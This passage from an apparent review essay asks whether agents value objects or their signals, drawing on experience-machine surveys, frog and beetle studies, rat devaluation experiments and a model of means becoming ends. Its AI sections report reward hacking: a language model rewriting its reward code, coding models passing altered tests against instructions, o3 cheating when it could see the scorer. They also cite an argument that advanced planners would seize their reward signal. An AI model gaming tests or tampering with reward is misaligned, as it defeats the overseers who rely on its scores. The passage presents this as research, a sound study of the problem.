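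Weijers tried to remove status quo bias from both options. He asked his students to advise a stranger, Boris, who had unknowingly spent half his life in a machine and half in reality. Nearly all of Boris's most enjoyable experiences had happened in the machine. The students had to say which life would be best for Boris, ignoring the effects on anyone else, and about 55 percent chose the machine. In later conference slides titled *Experience Machine Experiments*, Weijers (2018) attributes a change of 12 percentage points to neutralising the status quo, another 12 to choosing for a stranger, and 16 more to reducing other distractions.

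Rowland (2017), in *Our Intuitions about the Experience Machine*, points out that Boris's life in the machine was also much more pleasant. People who value both pleasure and reality could recommend the machine if they thought the extra pleasure was worth the loss of reality. Rowland changed the story so that Boris would be equally happy either way, and asked 81 people online. This time 73 (90 percent) recommended reality.

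The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Experience Machine* considers this study badly flawed because participants could not answer that the two lives were equally good. Rowland replies that participants also had to explain their choices, and only one of the 73 said it made no difference. Another problem is that participants in this version give up nothing by choosing reality, so someone who thought there was a small chance that reality mattered would choose it just in case. The result therefore suggests that many people give reality some weight, but it doesn't show how much.

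All these studies have a more basic limitation as evidence of what people value. Their main target is *prudential* hedonism, the view that only pleasure makes a person's life go well for that person. Boris's advisers had to say what was best for him, but people can also value things that do nothing for their own wellbeing. Some of Weijers's students refused to plug in because they had responsibilities to others. In Löhr's *The experience machine and the expertise defense*, which tested whether philosophers are less prone to bias than other people, one philosopher wrote that he or she could not ignore a husband and son. The encyclopedia counts such answers as failures to follow the instructions, since the scenario tells people to set other people's needs aside. Yet these answers are some of the most relevant evidence in the surveys on whether people value only their own experiences.

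A psychological hedonist can still say that people refuse because the thought of plugging in distresses them now, much as some people avoid the dentist even though they know they would be better off going. According to the encyclopedia, this explains part of the result. It probably does, but the hedonist still has to explain why the thought is distressing. For the person with a husband and son, the obvious answer is that this person cares about them.

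Weijers found signs of this in two surveys that asked American adults about permanently entering a machine that provided enhanced copies of everyone they loved. In one, 42 percent of 140 people said they should accept. The other asked another 101 people to imagine that their family and friends had all moved into machines of their own and would be out of reach for good, and 68 percent said they should accept. Many people apparently saw less reason to stay in reality once the real people had gone. But a life without family and friends is also lonelier, so a hedonist can explain the difference too.

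### Reward in learning agents

In artificial agents, researchers can study more directly how a reward signal relates to a goal, because designers choose the signal. In reinforcement learning, a program tries actions and receives a number, called the reward, that depends on the results. Alex Turner, an AI safety researcher, argued in *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022) that it is usually a mistake to describe such a program as wanting reward.

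His argument depends on how a common family of training methods works. A neural network assigns a probability to each possible action, and the program picks one. The training method then adjusts the network to make that action more likely in similar situations if the reward is higher than expected, and less likely if it is lower. The reward determines the size and direction of the adjustment, but the network need not receive the reward as an input or contain any representation of it.

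Suppose engineers reward a robot each time it picks up a stamp. Training strengthens whatever processes in the robot's network led it to stamps, such as turning towards small rectangles with perforated edges. If the engineers switch off the reward and stop training, the robot keeps collecting stamps. Turner thinks reward shapes what an agent comes to want, which may be stamps, small rectangles or something else. In Schroeder's theory of desire, the reward signal plays a similar role in people.

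Sam Ringer defended the same point later in 2022 by comparing training to dog breeding. A breeder who keeps choosing the friendliest puppies will get friendlier dogs, but no dog has to be trying to get chosen.

Turner's argument does not cover every learning agent. Some programs plan by searching for the actions with the highest predicted reward, so reward is their target. Michael Cohen, Marcus Hutter and Michael Osborne argued in 2022 that a sufficiently advanced planner of this kind would have reason to take control of the reward signal. Turner's argument also does not rule out that a network trained in the ordinary way could learn about reward and start to pursue it. If thinking about how to score well leads to higher scores, training will strengthen that habit too. In experiments by Carson Denison and colleagues (2024), a language model that had learned to cheat on easier tasks occasionally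 rewrote the code that calculated its reward, though in well under 1 percent of trials.

One could also reply that people do pursue reward but are bad at it. Someone with money and free time who says "I love new experiences" seems to have noticed what they find rewarding and gone after it directly. But that example describes one person, and plenty of people spend their free time worrying about their children. Turner's argument shows that a reward signal can shape an agent's goals without becoming one of them. Whether a particular agent has reward as a goal depends on what that agent learned.

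### Pleasure as a representation

Carruthers, in *Pleasure and Desire*, argues that pleasure is itself a representation, whereas both sides so far have treated it as a feeling that people might or might not seek. Pleasure carries information about adaptive value (roughly, how good something is for survival and reproduction), and displeasure carries information about how bad something is for them. People don't think of pleasure this way and experience it only as a quality that comes in degrees. But because it carries this information, it can be correct or incorrect.

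On this view, people decide by imagining an outcome and feeling some degree of pleasure or displeasure, which becomes part of how they represent the outcome. A desire is a representation of an outcome that includes pleasure. When a parent imagines their child sleeping comfortably, the parent wants that outcome, and the pleasure is how the parent's mind rates it as good.

This lets a critic of hedonism accept most of the hedonist's evidence. Carruthers thinks pleasure and displeasure play a part in nearly all decisions, and that philosophers have underestimated them. But if these feelings represent how good things are, their part in decisions doesn't show that people want only pleasure, since beliefs play a part in every decision too and that doesn't show that people want only beliefs.

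Heathwood explains pleasure in terms of desire, while Carruthers does the reverse. Carruthers objects that people enjoy finishing an unpleasant task without wanting the moment to continue or wanting another task, so enjoying something can't consist in wanting more of it. Heathwood can answer that by "desire" he means favouring something, and people can favour what they already have. The argument against hedonism doesn't depend on which of them is right, since both views allow people to desire things other than pleasure.

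The more serious difficulty is that people don't seem to care about adaptive value. An adoptive parent's delight in a child may misrepresent the parent's prospects of passing on genes, but the parent is not mistaken to love the child. Carruthers can reply that the desire is for the child's wellbeing, and that only its pleasure component represents adaptive value. The object of the desire then remains outside the parent's head, and the pleasure could be inaccurate about adaptive value even though the parent wants exactly what they think they want.

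Even if pleasure is a representation, people can still want it for its own sake. When they pay for a massage or put sugar-free sweetener in their coffee, they may want only the sensation. Hedonism is plausible for such desires, but hedonists mistakenly treat a parent's worry about a child as the same kind of desire because both involve feelings.

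## How to tell whether an agent values the object or its signal

To judge whether people want a sensation or something beyond it, we rely partly on what they tell us and partly on what we would want ourselves. Neither helps much with an animal or a machine. Philosophers looking for a more general method have mostly used frogs as their example.

### What the frog snaps at

A frog flicks out its tongue at almost anything small, dark and moving. Enough of these things are edible to keep the frog alive. Just before the tongue goes out, something changes in the frog's visual system, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content* sets out the long dispute over what that inner state represents. It might stand for a fly, for food, for a small dark moving thing, or only for a pattern on the frog's retina. The answer determines when the frog has made a mistake:

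| What triggers the snap | "Fly" | "Food" | "Small dark moving thing" | "Pattern on the retina" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A fly | correct | correct | correct | correct |
| A small edible beetle | mistaken | correct | correct | correct |
| A lead pellet rolling past | mistaken | mistaken | correct | correct |
| An image projected straight onto the retina | mistaken | mistaken | mistaken | correct |

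The frog does the same thing in every row, so we can't find the right column by watching it snap.

Garson's *Do Constancy Mechanisms Save Distal Content?* separates two disagreements that the table mixes. His example is a group of cells in a toad's midbrain that fire when a worm goes by. Some philosophers think the firing means "worm", some "edible snack", and some "small elongated object moving along its own length". They all agree that the firing is about the worm and disagree only about which of the worm's properties it represents. The second disagreement is over why the firing is about the worm rather than the worm-shaped image on the toad's retina. Philosophers call this the problem of distal content.

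Theorists who explain desires by what they evolved to bring about saw biological function as the obvious way to tell whether an agent values an object or its signal. Jerry Fodor argued that function can't decide this if flies and small dark moving things always go together in a frog's pond, because we can then describe the function as catching either one.

The standard reply is that selection depends on causes. Hearts make a thumping sound when they pump, but only the pumping kept animals alive, so pumping is their function. This reply works for hearts but not for frogs. The frog's ancestors got food by spotting dark specks, and both the spotting and the swallowing helped them survive, so there is some reason to call either one the function. The same is true of the steps that took the magnetic bacteria to suitable water.

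### Food, dark specks or neither

As with the bacteria, Millikan looks at whatever uses the state. The frog's visual system produces the state, and its prey-catching system uses it. The function of the prey-catching system is to feed the frog, and whenever it fed the frog's ancestors, there was food where the tongue landed. So the state represents food, and a frog that snaps at a pellet is mistaken. This also seems to rule out the retinal image as what the state represents, since retinal images don't feed frogs. But an earlier version of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy article points out that a frog can't catch food it can't detect. Light from the fly and an image on the retina were therefore also present whenever the system worked, and it isn't clear that Millikan's account excludes them from what the state represents.

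Critics also complain that Millikan's account makes the content of the frog's state too detailed. An infected fly would do the frog no good, nor would a healthy one with a crow nearby, so the state might mean "uninfected food with no crow nearby". Millikan replies that the frog's eyes would then have to pick up something that carries information about infections and crows, and they don't. This reply is reasonable, but it makes the content depend partly on what the frog can detect.

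Karen Neander gives much more weight to what the detector responds to. She holds that a sensory state represents whatever the detector has the function of responding to, and that selection can favour only a sensitivity the detector has. A frog's eyes respond to size, darkness and movement, but not to nutritional value. The state therefore represents something like "small dark moving thing", and a frog that snaps at a pellet is not making a mistake. Frogs can still be wrong on this view. For example, a frog with damage to its thalamus, a part of the brain, will try to catch an experimenter's hand or even its own legs.

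To exclude the retina, Neander adds that selection favoured responding to retinal patterns as a means of responding to things in front of the frog. Garson explains a difficulty that Peter Schulte found with this. In the example, some insects turn red when they eat potassium, and toads that need potassium have evolved to catch only the red ones. By Neander's reasoning, the toads respond to red as a means of responding to potassium. The toad's state would then be about potassium, the kind of hidden property Neander wanted to keep out of perception.

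Fred Dretske held that a state represents what it has the function of indicating. One thing indicates another if, in the right conditions, it never occurs without the other. In a neighbourhood where only people ring doorbells, a ringing bell indicates that someone is at the door. If people started making doorbells out of nuts and squirrels began to ring them, a ringing bell would no longer indicate this. The definition doesn't settle what the bacteria's magnets represent, because they indicate suitable water only by indicating the direction of the magnetic field. Dretske accepted that a creature with only one way of detecting something has no clear capacity to be wrong.

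Some philosophers accept this uncertainty about the frog. Bergman compares it to ordinary vagueness and thinks it doesn't spread to human beliefs and desires. Others are still looking for a single answer. *Beyond Black Dots and Nutritious Things* considers Millikan's and Manolo Martínez's proposals the two best. Martínez suggests that the frog's state represents the natural kind that explains why smallness, darkness, movement and food value so often occur together, which in practice means flies.

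The dispute affects what we say an animal wants. Paul Pietroski imagines a species, the kimu, who are colour-blind until a mutation gives some of them a brain state that responds to red. They enjoy this state, so every morning they climb the nearest hill to see the sunrise or some red flowers. Predators called snorf hunt in the valley at dawn, and the mutation spreads only because it keeps the kimu away from them. On Millikan's theory, the brain state means that there are fewer snorf in that direction, and nothing in a kimu represents red. Pietroski thinks the kimu want to see red and may know nothing about snorf. He says they would eagerly join a crowd of snorf if someone planted a red flag in the middle of it.

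Carolyn Price defends Millikan on the grounds that avoiding snorf is a better reason for climbing a hill than seeing something red. It is, but that doesn't make it the kimu's reason. A kimu that has never seen a snorf, couldn't recognise one and readily walks into a crowd of them does not seem to care about avoiding them. At most, avoiding snorf is the function of its climbing. Millikan may be right about what the state is for, but the flag seems a better guide to what the kimu value.

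### Many signals for one thing

The frog is a hard case partly because so little processing happens between what its eyes detect and the strike of its tongue. *Perceiving the World Outside* (Schulte, 2018) responds to this problem by drawing on perceptual constancy, the ability to track a stable feature of an object while the stimulation at the senses changes. A tennis ball looks about the same size as it flies away, although its image on the retina shrinks. If a single inner state goes with many different retinal images but only one size of ball, it is hard to say which image the state could be about, and the natural answer is that it is about the ball.

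Midwife toads illustrate the change. About two weeks after metamorphosis, they judge prey mainly by the angle it takes up in their view. An animal 1 centimetre long at a distance of 10 centimetres takes up about 5.7 degrees, and so does one 2 centimetres long at 20 centimetres, so the young toads would treat the two much alike. By about six months, they can take distance into account and judge the prey's real size. On Schulte's approach, the older toads have a better claim to represent the size of the prey rather than only the size of its image.

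Dretske's own solution was more general, since it applies to any set of routes from an object to an inner state. Suppose an animal can detect a rattlesnake by sight or by sound, and either one puts it into the same inner state. On Dretske's argument, the state is about the snake, because the sight and the sound can each produce it without the other. Garson prefers this solution because constancy mechanisms seem to work within a single sense.

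Both versions face the objection that the state could be about a list of signals. The rattlesnake state might mean "snake-like sight or snake-like sound", and the tennis ball state might mean "this retinal image, or that one, or that one". Schulte answers that we should prefer the content that is least like a list. Garson thinks this is probably correct but finds it ad hoc, and again prefers Dretske's answer, which appeals to learning. A kangaroo rat that can also learn to recognise snakes by smell has no fixed list of signals, since it can always learn new ones, but they are all signals of snakes.

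Barry Loewer objected that animals stop learning when they die, so each ends up with a complete list after all. Garson has a good reply. At any one time only certain signals will trigger the rat's state, but no mechanism in the rat has the function of responding to exactly those. The mechanism's function is to respond to whatever signals learning adds. A worse problem for Dretske is that some perception appears to be innate. His account implies that an animal born able to recognise snakes couldn't mistake a stick for one until it had learned something, which is hard to believe. The midwife toads may pose the same problem, because their sense of real size doesn't necessarily depend on experience.

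People meet all these conditions easily. A parent can find out about a child from the monitor, a hand on the forehead or a neighbour's phone call, and will learn to read a new thermometer in a minute. This is strong evidence that the parent represents the child, but not that the parent values her, because a burglar may track the same child by sight and sound solely to avoid waking her. We can use constancy and multiple routes to identify what an agent can represent, but we still need to find out which of those things it values.

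### Separating the object from the signal

The object and its signal normally occur together, so to tell which one an agent values, we have to separate them and see which it follows. We can present the signal without the object, as in Pietroski's red flag example, or the object without the signal, as when a child is ill but the monitor is silent.

An agent that follows the signal once may still value the object. A duck hunter's decoy attracts ducks that want company, and a good enough one will also fool a birdwatcher who cares only about real ducks. What the agent does next is better evidence, as with the two parents who learned that the monitor's battery was dead. The birdwatcher walks closer, sees painted wood and leaves. The test therefore covers both whether the agent follows the object or the signal and whether it corrects itself when it can discover that the object is missing.

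Removing the object while keeping its signal gives evidence of which one an agent values only if the agent can discover that the object is gone. Suppose we think it equally likely that the agent values the object or the signal. As long as the two occur together, both possibilities predict the same behaviour, and even a thousand observations leave us at 50 percent. Now suppose we remove the object, keep the signal and let the agent find out. Say that an agent that values the object would leave nine times in ten, and one that values the signal one time in ten. If the agent leaves, the probability that it values the object rises to 0.9 / (0.9 + 0.1), or 90 percent. But if the agent cannot find out, it will stay in either case, and seeing it stay leaves us at 50 percent.

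### Gull chicks and beer bottles

The best-known experiments of this kind are on herring gulls. *Tinbergen revisited* (ten Cate, Bruins and colleagues, 2009) describes how the chicks peck at a red patch on the lower part of the parent's yellow bill. The pecking prompts the parent to bring up food. In 1950 Niko Tinbergen and A. C. Perdeck published tests in which they offered chicks models instead of parents. A long, thin red rod with three white stripes near the tip drew more pecks than a realistic model of a gull's head, by the usual account about a quarter more. Biologists call an exaggerated signal that works better than the natural one a *supernormal stimulus*. Because of this finding, Hailman included a very long, thin bill among his cardboard models of another species in *Pecking of Laughing Gull Chicks*.

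In a related experiment, Tinbergen varied the colour of the patch. The chicks pecked more at black than at red, but textbooks came to report that they like red best. Carel ten Cate traced how the story changed. The blogger Machteld (2013) reproduces his summary, according to which later publications drifted from the original data on when and how the experiment was done and what it found. According to a news report in Blipfoto's *Life in Newburgh on Ythan*, ten Cate's group repeated the work with Tinbergen's design and also found more pecking at black than at red. When they showed each colour equally often, which Tinbergen had not done, the chicks tended to prefer red. So Tinbergen was probably right about red, though his own data did not show it.

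That correction concerns the patch, not the striped rod, but the rod is also weaker evidence than it looks. Later experiments gave some support to the idea that chicks are drawn to food that is thin, red or striped. If so, the rod may attract them as food rather than as an improved parent. The chicks have also only just hatched and have hardly met a parent. They have little to compare the rod with, so their pecking doesn't tell us much about what they would do if they knew their parents better.

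Adult jewel beetles had more opportunity to notice their mistake. The Australian jewel beetle is about 4 centimetres long, glossy and golden brown. According to Australian Geographic's *Australia's beer-loving jewel beetle*, males fly a metre or two above the ground looking for the large, flightless females. In September 1981, two entomologists at Dongara, in Western Australia, noticed males trying to mate with discarded 375 ml beer bottles, so they put four bottles side by side on open ground. KUNC's *The Love That Dared Not Speak Its Name* (2013) quotes their results. Two of the bottles attracted beetles within half an hour, and the entomologists saw six males mount the bottles. None left until the entomologists removed it, and one stayed on its bottle while ants bit its genitals.

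The cause is less certain than the behaviour. In *Beetles on the Bottle*, Gwynne and Rentz (1983) suggested that the males were responding to the colour of the glass and to light reflecting from its small bumps, much as it does from a female's dimpled wing cases. Their observations, of four bottles and six beetles, can't separate the effect of the colour from that of the bumps. Rangers in Western Australia have since seen male jewel beetles head for fluorescent orange safety clothing, which has a very different texture but may reflect light in a similar way.

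The beetle's staying on the bottle doesn't show that it values a brown shine rather than females, even though it had the bottle under its feet, plenty of time and, in one case, a strong incentive to leave. A beetle may be unable to tell a female from a bottle. If so, one that wanted a female would also stay, and six beetles that stay are no better evidence than one. The theories of content divide as they did over the frog. On Millikan's, the male's state represents a female and the beetle is badly mistaken, while on Neander's, the state represents something like "large, brown and dimpled" and the beetle is right.

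### Rats and spoiled food

*Instrumental Responding following Reinforcer Devaluation* (Adams and Dickinson, 1981) showed that rats do better. Its experiment is the basis for Dickinson's test of whether an animal is pursuing a goal. Hungry rats learned to press a lever for one kind of food and received another kind whether or not they pressed. The experimenters then injected some rats with lithium chloride, which causes nausea, after they ate the food from the lever, and injected others after they ate the free food. Finally, the experimenters returned the lever, but pressing it no longer produced anything.

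The rats that had learned to dislike the food from the lever pressed less than the others. All the rats had been ill, so illness alone doesn't explain the difference. Pressing produced no food in the final test, so the rats couldn't have learned during it that the lever now led to unpleasant food. They had to combine two things they had learned separately, that the lever produces this food and that this food is now bad. In a related experiment with thirsty rats, the outcomes of different actions differed only in a minor flavour. When the experimenters made one flavour unpleasant, the rats cut back on the action that had produced it. So rats seem to represent the outcomes of their actions in some detail.

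Long training can remove the effect. Adams reported in 1982 that rats pressed less for spoiled food if they had earned 100 pellets before it was spoiled, but not if they had earned 500, apparently because they were by then pressing out of habit. Rats also form habits sooner when food becomes available only after a certain time, however fast they press, than when more pressing reliably earns more food. The change is harder to produce in people. Sanne de Wit and colleagues reported in 2018 that five attempts to produce it with extra training had failed.

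A rat can therefore pass the test in its first week and fail it in its third, with the same lever and the same food. The overtrained rat still leaves the spoiled food alone when offered it in a dish, so it would be wrong to conclude that it now values pressing levers. Its lever pressing has stopped depending on what it wants, so a test that measures only the pressing gives the wrong answer about what the rat values.

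### Trained AI systems

Researchers run the same kind of test on AI systems, where the object is the task and the signal is the score. Lauro Langosco and colleagues (2022) trained an agent on a video game in which a coin always lay at the right-hand end of the level. When they put the coin elsewhere, the agent often ran past it to the end, so it had learned to go right rather than to get the coin. Placing the coin at random in even a small share of the training levels greatly reduced the problem. Newer studies test language models that write code. *ImpossibleBench* (2025), by Ziqian Zhong, Aditi Raghunathan and Nicholas Carlini, altered automatic tests to contradict the written instructions, so that a model could pass only by doing the wrong thing. On one set of tasks, OpenAI's GPT-5 passed 76 percent of the time. But how often a model cheats can depend heavily on the setting. METR, an organisation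 that evaluates AI systems, reported in 2025 that OpenAI's o3 tried to cheat in 39 of 128 runs on research tasks where it could see the whole scoring program, but in only 8 of 1,087 runs on another set of tasks. In August 2026, METR reported that the agents in a later investigation seemed mainly interested in how the scorer worked. These results are good evidence that some models follow the score when it conflicts with the task, but they don't show that any model values the score for its own sake, because a model that passes a faulty test may have taken the test to be what the user wanted.

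### What behaviour leaves undecided

Each experiment separates the object from one signal, but other signals always remain. When rats stopped pressing for food that had made them ill, they showed that they weren't pressing merely for the sake of pressing. The experiment doesn't show whether they wanted the food or its pleasant taste, because the illness also made the food taste worse to them, so a rat that cared only about pleasure would have stopped too.

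Bernard Balleine's experiment on hunger doesn't show whether rats value food or the pleasure of eating it, because both accounts predict the same result. He trained rats that had already eaten to press a lever for a new food, then tested them hungry, without giving them any. Hunger made a detectable difference to how much they pressed only if they had previously been given that food while hungry. So a rat's pressing seems to depend on how good the food was when it last tried it, and not directly on how much it needs to eat. A hedonist would say that the rat is after the enjoyment. But if Carruthers is right that pleasure is how an animal represents the value of things, the rat is after the food, and it had to taste the food while hungry to learn what it was worth.

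We need a different sort of choice to tell whether an agent values an object or only its own pleasure or belief. Suppose a parent has to choose between two futures. In one, the child is well but the parent will always believe that she is ill. In the other, the child is ill but the parent will always believe that she is well. A parent who wants only the comforting belief should choose the second. The experience machine offers the same kind of choice, but about a whole life instead of one belief. An agent can face such a choice only if it can think about its own future beliefs and about their being false, so we can't use this test on a rat.

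As with the experience machine, a hedonist can say that a parent who chooses the first future only wants to avoid an upsetting thought. No further choice will rule that out, since the parent will have some feeling about every option. Examining how the choice comes about could settle it. For example, someone who read the programs of Soares's two stamp-collecting robots could tell them apart before anyone offered to tamper with the counter.

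Nobody can yet read a parent's brain like that. A beetle's might be easier to read, but that might not settle the matter. If we found a circuit that responded to brown, shiny, dimpled surfaces, and found nothing in the beetle that distinguished a female from a bottle, we would know everything about how it chooses. Millikan would still say that it was looking for a female, and Neander that it was looking for a brown shine, and no further experiment on the beetle could show who was right.

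## How a proxy takes the place of a valued object

People may begin by wanting one thing and end up wanting something that was once only a sign of it or a means to it. A beetle that can't tell a female from a bottle doesn't switch in this way from valuing one to valuing the other. Evolution can also give an animal a desire for a proxy from birth, so that it never wants the target.

### Tastes that once led to offspring

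Natural selection favours traits that lead to surviving offspring, but people are born with or develop desires for other things, such as sugar, warmth and sex. For most of human history, sweet food was mainly ripe fruit and honey, and people who liked it got energy they needed. People who enjoyed warmth avoided freezing, and people who enjoyed sex had children. They didn't need to know about these connections to benefit from them.

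Valuing the means to a goal also makes learning faster. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2025) cites work by Satinder Singh and colleagues on reward functions that evolve by selection. These functions often reward steps towards a goal as well as the goal itself, because a learner then finds out sooner whether it is doing well. An animal rewarded only for having grandchildren, for example, would learn little about what to eat.

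The connections have since weakened. Sugar now comes mostly without the fruit, and contraception separates sex from offspring. Most people who use contraception are pleased when it works, so it would be odd to say that they really wanted offspring all along.

Early humans had no concept of genetic fitness, and nobody had to represent it for a taste for sweetness to evolve. Sweetness is a proxy only in the sense that selection favoured the taste because eating sweet food used to increase fitness. The taste didn't replace an earlier concern for descendants, because there was none. Parents' concern for their children is a proxy in the same sense, but few parents who learn this conclude that they have been valuing the wrong thing.

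### What genes can build in

Evolution didn't produce people who simply want descendants, possibly because that desire requires a concept of descendants, which people have to learn. Turner (2022) argues in *Human values and biases are inaccessible to the genome* that genes cannot directly attach a feeling to a learned concept.

One of Turner's examples is the fear of death. To build in this fear directly, genes would have to create a circuit that is active only when a person thinks about death, which means connecting it to the neurons that carry that concept. But children acquire the concept over years, and it probably won't form at a predictable place in the brain, so genes can't specify the connection in advance. Turner compares this to engineers who want an AI system to value trees. They may be confident that the system will learn what a tree is, but before training they can't write a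 program that finds the concept inside it and counts the trees.

Signals from the senses, by contrast, arrive at predictable places, so genes could connect the nerve cells leaving the retina to a simple detector for cute faces, and connect that detector to reward. Turner concludes that genes directly build in only fairly simple machinery like this. People's concern for their families must then come from learning that starts with these simple responses.

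Turner argues that the concept of a person does not form at the same distance from the visual areas in everyone, because people who are blind from birth develop very differently organised brains. A circuit that relied on the usual location would miss the concept in these people, so they would lack whatever concern for others the circuit produces. He thinks it far more likely that no such circuit exists. He first put the chance that evolution had found some other way to detect thoughts about people at under 4 percent. After talking to another researcher, he raised his estimate for access to several such concepts to about 8 percent, then later lowered it to 3.

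A commenter on the essay objected that genes need not encode where a concept will form, only a crude detector that is active at the same time as the concept, so that the brain can learn to connect the two. The commenter called this proxy matching and gave imprinting as an example. A newly hatched chick has an inborn circuit that responds to large moving things nearby, which are nearly always its parents. While the chick follows them, it learns what they look like, and this learned recognition gradually takes over from the inborn circuit. After that, the chick follows only its parents or something very like them. Early on, however, a chick may mistakenly imprint on a human or a glider.

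Turner asked whether this could be reliable enough, and what crude signal could pick out a thought such as "someone is cheating me". The commenter replied that it works reliably only if the animal's early surroundings are normal. That seems a fair concession, and it fits the failures with gliders. A second commenter suggested that genes can also use signals from inside the body, such as hunger, which older regulatory systems already produce. Turner largely agreed but didn't see how this would help explain love for one's family.

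All of them accept that genes start an animal off with a crude signal. They disagree about whether a learned concept can later replace that signal. If it can, imprinting is the reverse of the other cases here, because the chick starts with a proxy and ends up attached to its mother.

### Means that become ends

People can also start to value a proxy during their own lifetimes. In the fourth chapter of *Utilitarianism* (1861), John Stuart Mill gives the example of money, which in itself is no more desirable than a pile of shiny pebbles. People first want money for what it buys. Because it so often leads to things they want, they come to associate it with satisfaction, and some then want it for itself. Mill observes that the desire to have money can become stronger than the desire to spend it, and can keep growing while the desires for things it could buy fade.

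Mill thinks virtue becomes an end in the same way. People may at first be honest because it brings them pleasure or protects them from pain, and later love honesty with no further purpose in mind. He says such things have become "a part of the end", meaning part of the person's happiness. This lets him admit that people want money and virtue for their own sake while still holding that they want only happiness.

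G. E. Moore ridiculed this move in *Hedonism*, a chapter of his *Principia Ethica* (1903). Mill defines happiness as pleasure and the absence of pain, and coins are neither, so a miser who really wants the coins wants something other than pleasure. Moore seems right, which makes the miser a counterexample to Mill's hedonism. But Mill's observation that people come to want money for itself doesn't depend on his hedonism, or on the money being part of their happiness.

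The psychologist Gordon Allport (1937) called this change "functional autonomy." In *The Functional Autonomy of Motives*, he argued that a motive can grow out of an earlier one and then stop depending on it. One of his examples is a former sailor who first went to sea to earn a living. Now a wealthy banker, he no longer needs the wages but longs for the sea more than ever. Many psychologists of Allport's time instead traced every adult motive to a few instincts, so they might have attributed a concert pianist's devotion to music to an instinct of self-assertion.

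His most striking example is a mother who did not want her child. At first she looks after him only because she fears the law and the neighbours' opinion, or hopes that he will support her in old age. With practice, she comes to love him. Later the child becomes a criminal and a drain on her money, and the neighbours criticise her for indulging him. Every reason she started with is now a reason to give him up, but she stands by him anyway.

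In each of Allport's cases, the evidence is that the motive continues after its original reward has gone. Schroeder distinguishes intrinsic desires from instrumental ones in the same way. But habits can outlast their rewards too, and some of Allport's evidence shows no more than habit. In one experiment he cites, Willard Olson put collodion, a liquid that dries to a film, on rats' ears and repeated this four days later. A month after the experiment began, the ears showed no trace of irritation, but the rats still made far more cleaning movements than other rats. These rats resemble the overtrained ones that kept pressing a lever for spoiled food, and there is little reason to think they had come to value clean ears. The mother is a much better case of valuing, because she has feelings about her son and presumably finds new ways to help him.

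William McDougall had objected to an earlier version of the theory. If a means can become an end through practice, he argued, the most practised skills should be the strongest motives, yet adults rarely walk or get dressed for the sake of it. Allport accepted this and amended the theory, holding that a skill motivates people only while it is incomplete. A toddler walks for the sake of walking until walking becomes automatic. Science, art and love remain motives throughout life because nobody ever finishes them.

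The amendment fits the miser, since there is always more money to acquire, but it fits the sailor less well, because he presumably learned to sail long before he became a banker. Allport admits in a footnote that some people go on liking walks. So incompleteness may help explain why some means become ends, but it doesn't seem necessary for a means to become an end.

In these cases, unlike those of evolved tastes, the person usually represented the original end. The sailor knew what wages were, and the miser knew what money could buy. Both could probably still explain those ends.

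### A model of getting stuck

A person who comes to like a means might just reach the end more eagerly. Marklund and colleagues show with a small mathematical model why someone might instead stay with the means and never reach the end. An agent moves between three states and receives a reward for each step it spends in one:

- In the *common* state, nothing much happens and the reward is 0.
- The *instrumental* state is a necessary stage on the way to the goal. It is unpleasant, with a reward of −1.
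- The *terminal* state is the goal itself. Its reward is a large number, M.

At each step, the agent can move or stay. Moving from the common state takes the agent to the instrumental state with only a small probability, ε. Moving from the instrumental state always leads to the goal, and the agent always returns from the goal to the common state. The best policy is the one with the highest long-run average reward per step.

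Suppose ε is 1/100 and M is 200. An agent that always tries to move spends an average of 100 steps in the common state, then one in the instrumental state and one at the goal. It earns 199 every 102 steps, or about 1.95 per step, which is the best it can do.

Suppose whoever sets the rewards thinks the instrumental state deserves some credit and gives it 10 instead of −1. The resulting proxy reward is correct in every other state.

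| Policy | True average reward | Proxy average reward |
|---|---|---|
| Stay in the common state | 0 | 0 |
| Keep moving and reach the goal repeatedly | 1.95 | 2.06 |
| Move to the instrumental state and stay there | −1 | 10 |

Under the proxy reward, the best policy is to stay in the instrumental state forever, which is the worst possible policy under the true reward. A much smaller error would have the same result. With these numbers, the proxy reward for the instrumental state only has to exceed about 1.98, a hundredth of the reward for the goal.

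The error is easy to make because an agent in the instrumental state is about to collect a reward of 200. Marklund and colleagues distinguish a state's *reward*, which the agent gets for being there, from its *value*, which also counts the rewards that are likely to follow. In this example, the instrumental state's value is about 195 higher than the common state's, and the goal's is about 198 higher. The instrumental state and the goal are therefore almost equal in value, although their rewards are −1 and 200.

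A proxy *conflates* reward and value if it is a mixture of them, (1 − β) × reward + β × value, where β is value's share. (Multiplying the mixture by a positive number or adding a constant makes no difference.) In the example, the agent gets stuck even if β is only 2 percent. Marklund and colleagues prove more generally that, for any fixed β above zero, staying in the instrumental state becomes the best policy as measured by the proxy once M is large enough and ε is small enough.

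Marklund and colleagues use the example of Alice, who chooses vegetables over ice cream, to show how means can get mixed up with ends. She might enjoy vegetables, or she might dislike them but eat them for her health. An assistant that assumes she enjoys them will keep cooking vegetables when it could look for healthier ice cream. Marklund and colleagues also prove that a standard method of learning a reward function from people's choices makes this mistake systematically. If people compare single steps by how well they expect things to go afterwards, the method learns the value of each state and treats it as the reward.

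Something similar happened when Borja Ibarz and colleagues trained agents on Atari games in 2018. In *Montezuma's Revenge*, the player has to cross a ladder to get a key. The learned reward function gave credit for getting close, and the agent climbed to the top rung and stayed there.

According to Marklund and colleagues, a situation is risky in this way when the agent can reach the goal only rarely but can repeat or prolong some stage on the way at will, even though that stage is worth little in itself. Saving for a house is an example. People may buy a house once or twice in their lives, but they can add to their savings every week. Over the years, even a slight liking for saving could give a miser more satisfaction than the house would have.

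The comparison with people is limited because nobody has shown that they maximise an average reward. The theorem covers only the three-state model, and Marklund and colleagues say that their definition of conflation is probably too strict for real settings. Rewarding progress also doesn't always cause trouble. In 1999, Andrew Ng and colleagues showed how to reward it without changing which policies are best. Roughly, the agent gets a bonus for reaching the instrumental state, gets nothing extra for staying there, and loses the bonus when it leaves.

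An agent that plans in this model can represent the goal accurately. It can distinguish all three states and know that one more move would take it to the third. It stays where it is because of how its reward ranks the states, so a better representation of them would not lead it to the goal.

### Answering an easier question

A proxy can also replace a target in someone's judgement while their values stay the same. In 2002, the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Shane Frederick described *attribute substitution*, in which someone asked to judge one thing, the target attribute, instead judges something that comes to mind more easily, usually without noticing. They thought this happens when the target attribute is hard to assess, a related attribute is easy to assess, and the person doesn't stop to check the answer.

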